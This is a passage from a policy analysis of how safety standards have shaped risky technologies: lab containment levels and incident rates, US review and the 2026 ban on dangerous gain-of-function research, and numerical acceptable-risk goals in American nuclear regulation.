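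This estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. Some of the incidents probably happened in lower-level laboratories, which raises the estimate. Fewer high-containment laboratories existed in 2000 than today, and many incidents go unreported, both of which lower it. The table therefore shows a tenfold range on each side, over ten years.

| Yearly chance per laboratory | 5 laboratories | 50 laboratories | 500 laboratories |
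|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 percent | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.4 percent | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 4 percent | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The United States had five BSL-4 laboratories in 2000, and the world had about fifty in operation in 2023. At the middle rate, the chance of at least one incident in a decade is 18 percent for five laboratories and 87 percent for fifty. Each of the fifty would need to cut its incident rate to a tenth to bring the chance back down to 18 percent.

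An incident in this sense is usually a single infected worker, and most do no lasting harm, but a few are much worse. In 2003 the SARS virus escaped six times from high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. In 2019 an outbreak of brucellosis, which Garbuglia and colleagues link to expired disinfectant, began in and around a veterinary research institute in Lanzhou, China. By November 2020 it had reached 10,528 cases, more than thirty times the number of incidents in the 22-year count. An average of ordinary incidents is therefore a poor basis for estimating total harm.

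Under-reporting is a serious problem even where reporting is compulsory. In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while helping to clean a chamber used to spray the bacteria. She was highly experienced with tuberculosis, which people catch by inhaling it, and her loose-fitting glasses were adequate for that work, but *Brucella* can enter through the eyes. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later but could not have known about the infection, which doctors identified only in April. The university did not report it, and its officials did not mention it when GAO asked them about exposures that November. CDC suspended the university's select agent work in 2007. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) described conflicting official accounts of an employee's death at a Russian plague institute.

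### What the standards added to the money

Funding and fear of attack explain most of the growth in American high-containment laboratories. The manual appeared in 1984, but by the end of 2000 the country had gained only three BSL-4 laboratories. Construction increased sharply when biodefense spending rose. King's College London links the growth in other countries to the anthrax letters, the SARS outbreak of 2003 and then COVID-19, after which nine countries announced plans for 12 more BSL-4 laboratories.

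Countries have also built high-containment laboratories without strong regulation. Of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety laws, regulations or mandatory training. In the United States, federal spending is a simpler explanation for the country's lead in BSL-3 capacity than strict oversight. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, an article on Brazil's laboratories, attributes that lead to strict federal oversight of high-risk research, often tied to grants, but GAO found that oversight was fragmented and relied on self-policing.

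The standards did affect what the money bought. Federal funders required compliance with the manual, so a university that wanted grants for work on dangerous germs needed a suitable laboratory. Gottron and Shea report that universities built high-containment space to compete for federal funds and to recruit faculty. Some owners built to BSL-3 even though they planned to work at BSL-2 for some time. Without the levels, the same money might have paid for fewer special rooms and more work with dangerous germs on ordinary benches. The number of high-containment laboratories is therefore a poor measure of how much dangerous research the standards enabled.

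The standards probably mattered most in deciding where laboratories could go. The federal government had long studied dangerous animal diseases on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, where the sea was an extra barrier. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose a mainland site, in Manhattan, Kansas, for the BSL-4 laboratory it planned as a replacement. Worldwide, 46 of the 62 existing or planned BSL-4 laboratories with known locations have more than 50,000 people living within two and a half miles. Officials probably could not have defended such sites without an accepted standard for keeping germs inside a building.

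There is less evidence that the standards persuaded people living near the laboratories. Scoles (2022), in *The future home of the world's most dangerous pathogens*, found that more than a decade after the government chose the Kansas site, nearby residents had legitimate safety questions and staff were still trying to calm a wider fear. In Saskatoon, Canada, VIDO, which operates another laboratory, published *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026) to explain to the public what the highest level means and how such facilities operate safely. Operators evidently expect the levels to reassure people, but neither case offers evidence as direct as the Cambridge council's vote on recombinant DNA.

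The regime constrained some institutions, which gave up the work when the rules tightened. After Congress strengthened the select agent rules in 2002, about 200 institutions destroyed their stocks or gave them to others rather than register.

In 2009, Gottron and Shea included among the options for Congress a moratorium on new construction until somebody had surveyed existing laboratories and assessed the national need. Congress did not impose one. Having a respected manual may have made a halt seem unnecessary, but support for biodefense research would probably have prevented one anyway. The standards made it easier to fund new laboratories and build them near people, while the anthrax letters and later epidemics largely determined how quickly they were built.

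### The case for the new laboratories

Defenders argue that the new laboratories make people safer. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes their research and disease surveillance as supporting global health security. In the United States, the clearest gain has been in diagnosis. In 1998, only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a BSL-3 public health laboratory. By March 2009 all fifty states had one, so every state could do some testing for dangerous germs in an emergency. Most BSL-4 laboratories worldwide are government public health institutions, and fewer than a fifth belong to the military.

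The record of infections also supports the defenders. By 1976 Pike had collected reports of 3,921 laboratory infections, about 4.4 percent of them fatal, or roughly 170 deaths. The later study found eight fatal incidents in 22 years, although far more high-containment laboratories were operating. The comparison is loose, because Pike's total covers several decades and the two counts used different methods. Even so, the danger of each laboratory probably fell substantially, partly because containment improved.

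Another claim is that good new laboratories replaced riskier work elsewhere. Some old laboratories were certainly poor. Seven months after the anthrax letters, Army inspectors at Fort Detrick, Maryland, found that anthrax had escaped from secure to unprotected parts of a building, and they called safety procedures there lax. But a new building does not by itself prevent procedural mistakes by staff, which accounted for 69 percent of the 309 incidents, and in 2009 the United States had no national training standards for these workers. GAO warned in 2007 testimony that new laboratories with less experience would carry greater risks. Two years later it wrote more cautiously that nobody knew how new and established laboratories compared.

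Expansion also gives more people the skill and access to do deliberate harm. In 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick for 28 years, was solely responsible for the anthrax attacks. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a scientist at an existing high-containment laboratory carried out the attacks that led the country to build many more of them.

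Of the seven American BSL-4 projects in progress in 2009, GAO identified only the Army's new laboratory at Fort Detrick as a replacement for an existing BSL-4 laboratory. Most of the growth was at BSL-3, where no agency knew how many laboratories existed, so nobody could say how many of the new ones had replaced less safe facilities.

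## Project review of gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Containment levels govern how a laboratory handles a dangerous germ, but not whether anyone should make it more dangerous. The US government has tried to decide that through *project review*, in which officials and experts weigh the risks and benefits of each proposed experiment before the government funds it. They can approve the experiment, ask for changes or reject it. The reviews first covered a few bird flu experiments and, from 2017, a wider range of germs.

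A *gain of function* is a genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature, and biologists also make them for many uncontroversial purposes. The dispute is about experiments that could make a germ with pandemic potential spread more easily, cause worse disease or get past existing immunity. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) traces the political use of the term to 2011.

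Even the narrower term "gain-of-function research of concern" has no settled definition. In 2016 a federal advisory committee proposed it for work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. GAO uses it for any change to a microbe that could raise the risk of illness or death in people, and so counted research on vaccines designed to spread by themselves among wild animals.

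### The flu papers and two halts

In 2011, two NIH-funded studies of H5N1 bird flu caused a controversy. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals, and they produced versions that did so in ferrets, a common stand-in for humans. By one estimate, H5N1 killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and that publishing the results might help someone make a weapon. Both papers were published in 2012.

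As with recombinant DNA, scientists called the first halt themselves. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted a year, until January 2013, when they ended it for countries that had decided under what conditions the research could go on. The United States had not yet done so. The next month the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, began to require department-level review before it funded experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It later extended the requirement to H7N9, another bird flu virus.

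The government imposed the second halt in October 2014, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The reasons included the flu controversy and a series of unrelated safety incidents at government laboratories. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work that might fall under the pause. The Congressional Research Service could not establish which of the 36 projects on the initial list stopped.

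OSTP used the pause to study risks and benefits, and in January 2017 it recommended a review process for agencies to adopt. HHS adopted such a framework that December, and funding could resume. Like the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines, the framework allowed research under conditions. The guidelines listed precautions for each class of experiment, while the framework made funding depend on a judgment about each project.

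### The benefits and risks that reviewers had to weigh

Supporters argue that viruses will keep mutating whatever scientists do, so it is better to learn which changes are dangerous before they appear in nature. Opponents reply that safer research, such as work on universal vaccines or faster vaccine manufacturing, could protect people just as well. Some would allow the disputed experiments only where no safer method could provide the same public health benefit.

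In January 2026 GAO published a review of the benefits of gain-of-function research, based mainly on literature from 2019 to 2024 and interviews with eight experts. Seven agreed that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them called the advances incremental. Four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19, and four disagreed. GAO chose the experts partly for their range of views, so the split is evidence that informed people disagree, but it doesn't show how many hold each view.

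Supporters and opponents disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. Supporters count knowledge that informs a vaccine years later, such as which mutations might let H5N1 spread between people, while opponents count only research that developers used directly. One expert told GAO that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody can know whether a mutation identified in a laboratory will appear there.

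The risks are also hard to estimate. No single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents, and some researchers doubt that a risk-benefit assessment can be reliable with so little data. Others point out that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

None of GAO's sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research. COVID-19 is the possible exception. In 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably emerged through a laboratory or research accident, while the minority considered both an accident and a natural origin plausible. One of GAO's eight experts blamed gain-of-function research for the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". If that expert is right, this one line of research has caused more harm than all recorded laboratory infections combined.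 Whether total harm rose therefore depends almost entirely on the disputed origin of COVID-19.

### What the 2017 framework let through

A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided whether a proposal needed review by the department. If it did, the researchers could go through the review, remove or change the disputed part, or submit a different proposal.

By July 2025, NIH had sent four projects to department-level review. Three received funding only after changes or cuts had made them acceptable, and the fourth did not receive any. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks but found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same scientific question.

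Four projects in more than seven years is very few. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the germs and toxins covered by a separate policy on research that others could misuse. Most of that work was probably not meant to make a germ more dangerous, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. The low count could mean that few scientists wanted to do the disputed experiments, or that the framework missed many of them. The count also excludes any scientists who dropped part of a project to avoid review.

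There is some evidence that the framework missed relevant work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had named the narrower class in 2016, later examined how agencies were identifying it and warned that their approach could overlook some research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (NSABB, 2023). The board considered the department-level review generally appropriate, so its main concern was the projects that never reached that review.

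The best-known dispute over what the framework covered concerns the EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the experiments tested whether modified viruses could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied. Defenders point out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its ability to spread. Critics think the pause should have covered the work. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* presents internal emails that the advocacy group obtained by suing NIH. Even if NIH applied its definition correctly, the case shows that oversight depended heavily on that definition.

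The White House paused the funding in 2014 and let agencies resume it once they had a review process. HHS was the only department to set one up. The framework therefore permitted research that a continued pause would have blocked, but not much, since so few projects passed through it. It was probably more restrictive than the rules before the pause, which required such a review only for certain bird flu experiments.

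The framework may have done more to legitimize research it did not cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the rules before 2025 argued that oversight was adequate because there were so few explicit gain-of-function projects. That argument is weak if there were few because the definition was narrow. Some members of Congress were not persuaded, and bills to ban or suspend funding were introduced in three successive Congresses from 2021.

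The public could not easily check the argument either. In December 2024, HHS agencies reported to the White House on research that others could misuse, including the risks reviewers had identified and the steps taken to reduce them, but did not publish these details. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO they did not release such information because nobody required them to. GAO recommended publishing the outcomes of risk reviews, the precautions and the number of higher-risk projects, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

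### The 2024 policy and the 2025 suspension

In May 2024 OSTP issued a policy to replace the 2017 framework and two older policies on research open to misuse. It would have covered more pathogens and given universities a larger role in reviewing projects. Under NIH's instructions, a researcher would flag a project that might fall into one of the two regulated categories, and a committee at the researcher's institution would help decide whether it did.

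The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and a suspension of such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for this work. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June, set out how the agency would terminate or suspend existing projects.

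The replacement took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, the suspension affected more projects than the four reviewed since 2017. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the new rules, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the paused projects concerned antibodies.

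### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition of such work. It applies to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

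1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the protection from a vaccine
3. making it resistant to treatments or preventive drugs, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
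7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The list covers a lot of ordinary microbiology and, unlike some earlier rules, isn't limited to named germs. The ban applies only if research with an outcome on the list is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy sets no number of deaths or probability of escape at which a consequence becomes significant.

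A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against these consequences. The ban therefore still involves a risk-benefit judgment, so two reviewers could agree on what an experiment would produce but disagree about whether the government may fund it.

A second category, *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to a listed outcome and to the same kind of consequences. Experts must think the outcome has a non-trivial likelihood. Agencies can fund this research after a single government-wide review body has checked that it does not meet the definition of the banned class.

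The lead researcher first decides whether a proposal might fall into either category and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the answer is yes or possibly, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five qualified members prepare a first risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to avoid banned research. The review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.

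The policy calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer, and its members must not have conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations to the agencies. It must publish an annual account of its recommendations, which would inform the public about decisions across the government.

Researchers must keep checking their work after funding begins. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who break the rules, or fail to recognize and report such a change, can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions face the same penalties. New grant terms also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so it is easier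 to sue for fraud over a false certification.

### What was in force by December 2026

The policy did not take full effect at once. It set three deadlines, counted from July 20.

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 (90 days) | The single review body |
| November 17, 2026 (120 days) | Guidance for research institutions and lists of foreign entities of concern |
| January 16, 2027 (180 days) | Each agency's own implementation guidance, new grant terms and the institutional committees |

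*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center (CIDRAP), gave mid-November as the implementation date. That fits the 120-day deadline for guidance to institutions, but agencies had until January to issue their own guidance. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged research as paused. Whether agencies met the October and November deadlines is uncertain. In early December, institutions still had about six weeks to set up their committees.

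The new policy also set out how the 2025 suspension would end. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Agencies can then process the flagged projects under the new rules. The policy therefore bans one class of experiments but, like the 2017 framework, sets conditions under which funding can resume for others that had been on hold.

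### Whether the ban is a stop rule

A *stop rule* is a condition, fixed in advance, under which an activity must halt. The 2026 policy has the form of a stop rule because it names prohibited outcomes and requires an immediate halt if a project may have produced one. It would almost certainly rule out federal money for a repeat of the 2011 flu experiments. Their stated aim was to find out whether a deadly virus could become more transmissible, so no researcher could plausibly describe increased transmissibility as an unforeseen side effect.

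Cases like the bat coronavirus experiments would be harder to classify. The fifth outcome, a change in the hosts or tissues that an agent can infect, is broader than the test NIH applied at the time. But a researcher could argue that the original virus already infected human cells, or that the experiment was too unlikely to cause serious harm. If the institution agreed, both would attest that the project was in neither category, and it would reach the review body only if somebody else objected.

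Funding agencies must review all of these negative attestations for proposals under consideration, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25 percent each year. If researchers filed 1,000 negative attestations and ten were wrong, an audit at the maximum rate would include two or three of the ten on average, and the auditors would still have to recognize the mistakes. The policy sets no minimum, so the review body could audit far fewer. Catching mistakes therefore depends largely on the agencies' review, which is the same kind of screening that NSABB feared was overlooking research under the 2017 framework.

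Having researchers classify their own work has some justification, since they usually know best what an experiment might produce. NSABB had criticized the 2017 framework for giving investigators and institutions too small a role in identifying risky projects. But the researcher who makes the first judgment may lose a grant, or at least several months, by answering honestly. The threat of losing federal funding for five years is meant to deter dishonest answers, and at a university that depends on federal grants it probably will in obvious cases. It has less effect where the definition leaves room for honest disagreement.

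In effect, the 2026 policy stops experiments that are openly meant to make a dangerous germ worse and requires project review for most others. It sets no limit on the number of risky projects. If the review body approved a hundred projects that each carried a small chance of an accident, nobody would have to calculate the combined risk.

### Too loose and too strict

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step toward holding other countries to American standards. For research at home, he wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work to detect, prevent and treat illness. Under that approach, research would again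 be judged by how safely a laboratory works, which opponents of the flu experiments consider insufficient when one escape could start a pandemic.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, was also uneasy, warning that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (comments excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the aim was to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases.

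The rule could both let dangerous projects escape review and deter useful ones, as Lipsitch feared. A researcher who is confident that a project is harmless can attest to that and may never face the review body. A more cautious researcher may abandon useful work that the rule was not meant to stop, because failing to recognize a banned result can mean losing five years of funding. The tuberculosis projects paused in 2025 suggest that the danger to useful work is real. If reviewers read the new test of societal consequences narrowly, some of those projects might resume, but more of the experiments that worry Lipsitch would also get through.

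### Research without federal money

The ban covers only federal funding. A 2023 study by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that the private sector carries out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Some other rules still apply to that work, including the registration of laboratories that hold select agents.

Universities and companies that receive any federal life sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research among their privately funded projects and report it to their main federal funder each year. The policy strongly encourages them to stop such work but does not forbid it. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may count against them in later applications for federal money.

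A ban on federal funding could push some experiments into private laboratories or to countries with weaker rules. It is hard to predict how many would move, because such research needs expensive facilities and NIH funded the work that started the controversy. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal within 180 days to fill any gaps in the government's powers. In July 2026, well after that deadline, the U.S. Government policy still left the matter to an interagency working group and stated that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

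## Acceptable risk in the regulation of nuclear power

After about thirty years of argument, American nuclear regulators put numbers on the risk they would accept, unlike the officials who wrote the 2026 policy on pathogen research. An *acceptable risk* is a level of risk that a regulator declares low enough for an activity to proceed. Once the regulator sets that level, a company only has to show that its reactor's risk falls below it, and opponents can no longer win by pointing out that an accident is possible.

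No reactor could meet a zero-risk rule like the one Congress wrote into food law in 1958, which banned any additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The Atomic Energy Act sets a much looser standard, "adequate protection," which a federal appeals court held in 1987 need not mean zero risk.

Radiation rules have also included a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). As McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, a limit sets the most radiation that a worker or neighbor may receive, and ALARA requires the operator to go below that limit wherever practical. An operator that already meets the limit must therefore keep looking for cheap reductions.

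ALARA rests on the *linear no-threshold* model (LNT), which assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe dose. At low doses it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer, as Pappas (2026) notes in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* The model therefore extrapolates from higher doses, where the effect is clear.

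In 1975 regulators put a price on "reasonably" by telling designers to add equipment to reduce routine radioactive releases if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person or shared among many. At a common estimate of five cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, designers had to spend up to about $2 million to prevent one death.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the liability cap

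The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made and tested nuclear weapons, the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

Insurers and manufacturers were the first groups that could have stopped the industry. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In March 1957, WASH-740, an AEC study, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Manufacturers told Congress they could not risk their companies on a liability of that size. Congress responded that September with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million per accident, 8 percent of the property damage estimated for the worst case.

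The Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents did not make reactors safer, but it is the best evidence that the regime enabled growth. In the 1970s, people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court. The trial judge found a substantial likelihood that Duke Power could not complete the plants without it, and in 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that finding while upholding the Act. Defenders of the Act had argued that without it the government would have built reactors itself. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065. Reactor owners now share most of the cost of a large accident, up to a total of about $16 billion.

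Safety engineering also changed where companies could build. In 1950 AEC advisers proposed an empty zone around each reactor with a radius, in miles, of 0.01 × √*P*, where *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need a radius of about 17 miles. The AEC soon accepted strong containment buildings and emergency cooling in place of most of that distance, and Consolidated Edison built a reactor at Indian Point, about 25 miles north of New York City. But when the company proposed a reactor in Queens in 1962, regulators were doubtful, and it withdrew the proposal.

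Because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, it had a reason to withhold unfavorable findings. In 1965 its experts updated WASH-740 for larger reactors and estimated that an accident could kill up to 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the work until 1973, by which time utilities had ordered most of the reactors now running. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate agency took over promotion.

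### Starr's comparison and the Reactor Safety Study

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had run a reactor company, asked in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) how safe a technology had to be for society to accept it. He looked for the answer in people's behavior, comparing deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value of the benefit for activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity.

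Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also thought that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. By his reckoning, a utility protecting its own investment would make reactors far safer than the public required.

People's tolerance of a risk is weak evidence that they accept it, because they may not know about it or may have no alternative. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents judged the current risks of many of them to be too high. Otway and Cohen had already reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions.

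Starr's method gave a target, but nobody could yet estimate whether reactors met it, because no large reactor had melted down. In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the first full attempt at such an estimate. The NRC published the resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail. They began with a possible first failure, such as a broken pipe, and drew an *event tree*, which branches each time a safety system works or fails. They estimated the chance of each system failing from the failure rates of its valves, pumps, switches and operators. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of one accident, and adding the probabilities of all the branches that end in melted fuel gives the probability of a meltdown.

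Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling fails in one break out of 100, and containment fails in one meltdown out of 50. The fuel then melts once in 100,000 reactor-years, and a large release follows once in 5 million. Multiplying these rates assumes that the failures are independent. If one pipe break in ten has a cause, such as an earthquake or fire, that also disables the cooling, meltdowns become about eleven times as likely. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

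The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its summary estimated that, with 100 reactors running, an American's yearly chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. It also estimated that a reactor accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike killing the same number.

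The Reactor Safety Study, published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, drew the heaviest criticism for its comparisons of nuclear accidents with other hazards. The comparisons counted people killed soon after an accident, but radiation kills mostly through cancers that appear years later. For the worst accident it considered, the study estimated about 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 later ones. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found the uncertainties "greatly understated", and could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

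In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as greater dangers than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Regulators had neglected this finding, the study's most useful, while using its reassuring estimate of overall risk.

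Calculated risks are still sensitive to assumptions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, analysts first rated the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, a plant with the same design and owner. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

### The 1986 safety goals

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island led the NRC to define how safe was safe enough, according to the staff paper *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001). An early NRC draft listed "public confidence in the safety of operating plants" among its aims. The regulator therefore expected a published standard to reassure the public as well as guide engineers.

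The final policy set two numerical objectives, which a later NRC document gives in full:

1. An average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
2. For people in the area near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

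The NRC applies the first objective within about one mile of a plant and the second within about ten. In a population with 2,000 cancer deaths per million people each year, the second objective allows a plant to add two deaths per million. Many industry commenters had wanted a limit of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) described the policy as a statement of "acceptable levels of risk".

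Deaths far from a plant are difficult to calculate, so in 1990 the NRC adopted a simpler working target of no more than one case of serious reactor core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The goals were not binding, but staff used them when deciding whether to make owners of existing plants pay for improvements, so a low calculated risk could justify requiring no further improvements.

The objectives cover deaths but not other losses. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, caused no known deaths from acute radiation sickness, but about 150,000 people left their homes, and Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its hardships. A plant could meet both American objectives and still have some chance of an accident that forces the evacuation of a region.

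### From one reactor to a fleet

The working target is a per-unit standard, so the expected number of accidents depends on how many reactors there are.

| Reactors | Expected core-damage events at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 10,000 years | 0.4% |
| 100 | One a century | 33% |
| 1,000 | One a decade | 98% |

With a thousand reactors, each would have to be ten times safer to bring the rate back to one event a century. The 1986 objectives do not require this, because they limit the risk to the average person near one plant, and building another plant 500 miles away hardly changes that risk.

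The worldwide record is somewhat worse than the target. In about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five large reactor cores. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per nearly 7,000 if Fukushima's three reactors count as one event. Three accidents are too few to give a precise rate, and Chernobyl's design would never have received an American license. But the record does not support claims that the real rate was ten or a hundred times better than the target.

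### Safety on paper

Three sociologists have argued, in different ways, that calculations and plans made reactors look more controllable than they were. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow held that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose failures spread too fast to stop. Extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely by adding parts. Perrow concluded that the United States should abandon nuclear power because no standard for individual plants would make it safe enough.

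John Downer objects that engineers would need tens of thousands of years of operation with the same design to confirm by observation that a reactor melts down less than once in 10,000 years. His *Rational Accidents* contrasts reactors with airliners, which fly millions of hours in large fleets of similar aircraft and change slowly from one model to the next, so their makers can learn the real failure rate. Reactors are too few and varied for this, so engineers have to rely on calculation. His *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) describes how experts defended the calculations after the accident by attributing it to Japanese failings or old designs.

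In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke uses the term *fantasy documents* for detailed plans for disasters that nobody has enough experience to manage, which serve mainly to persuade others that an organization is in control. One of Clarke's main cases is the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a reactor on Long Island. The reactor's owner planned for its own employees to direct traffic on crowded roads and assumed that most people would leave only if told to. At Three Mile Island, however, about 144,000 people had left after the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles, perhaps 3,500 people, to go.

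The emergency plan for the Shoreham plant is a good example of a fantasy document, but it did little to legitimize the expansion of nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required workable emergency plans for the area within ten miles of each reactor. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that no plan could protect its residents and refused to take part. The company finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially. The planning rule had given local officials a way to obstruct plants that earlier safety rules had not. The NRC weakened this power in 1987 by allowing companies to rely on their own plans where local governments would not cooperate, and in 1990 it licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire despite neighboring Massachusetts's refusal to cooperate.

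It is harder to show that the calculations themselves changed anyone's decision. Congress renewed the liability cap in December 1975, two months after Rasmussen's study came out, and Californians voted two to one against a strict nuclear initiative the next June, but both might have happened without the study. Just before the California vote, legislators passed a milder law barring new reactors until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of the waste. Even this milder law has blocked new plants in the state ever since.

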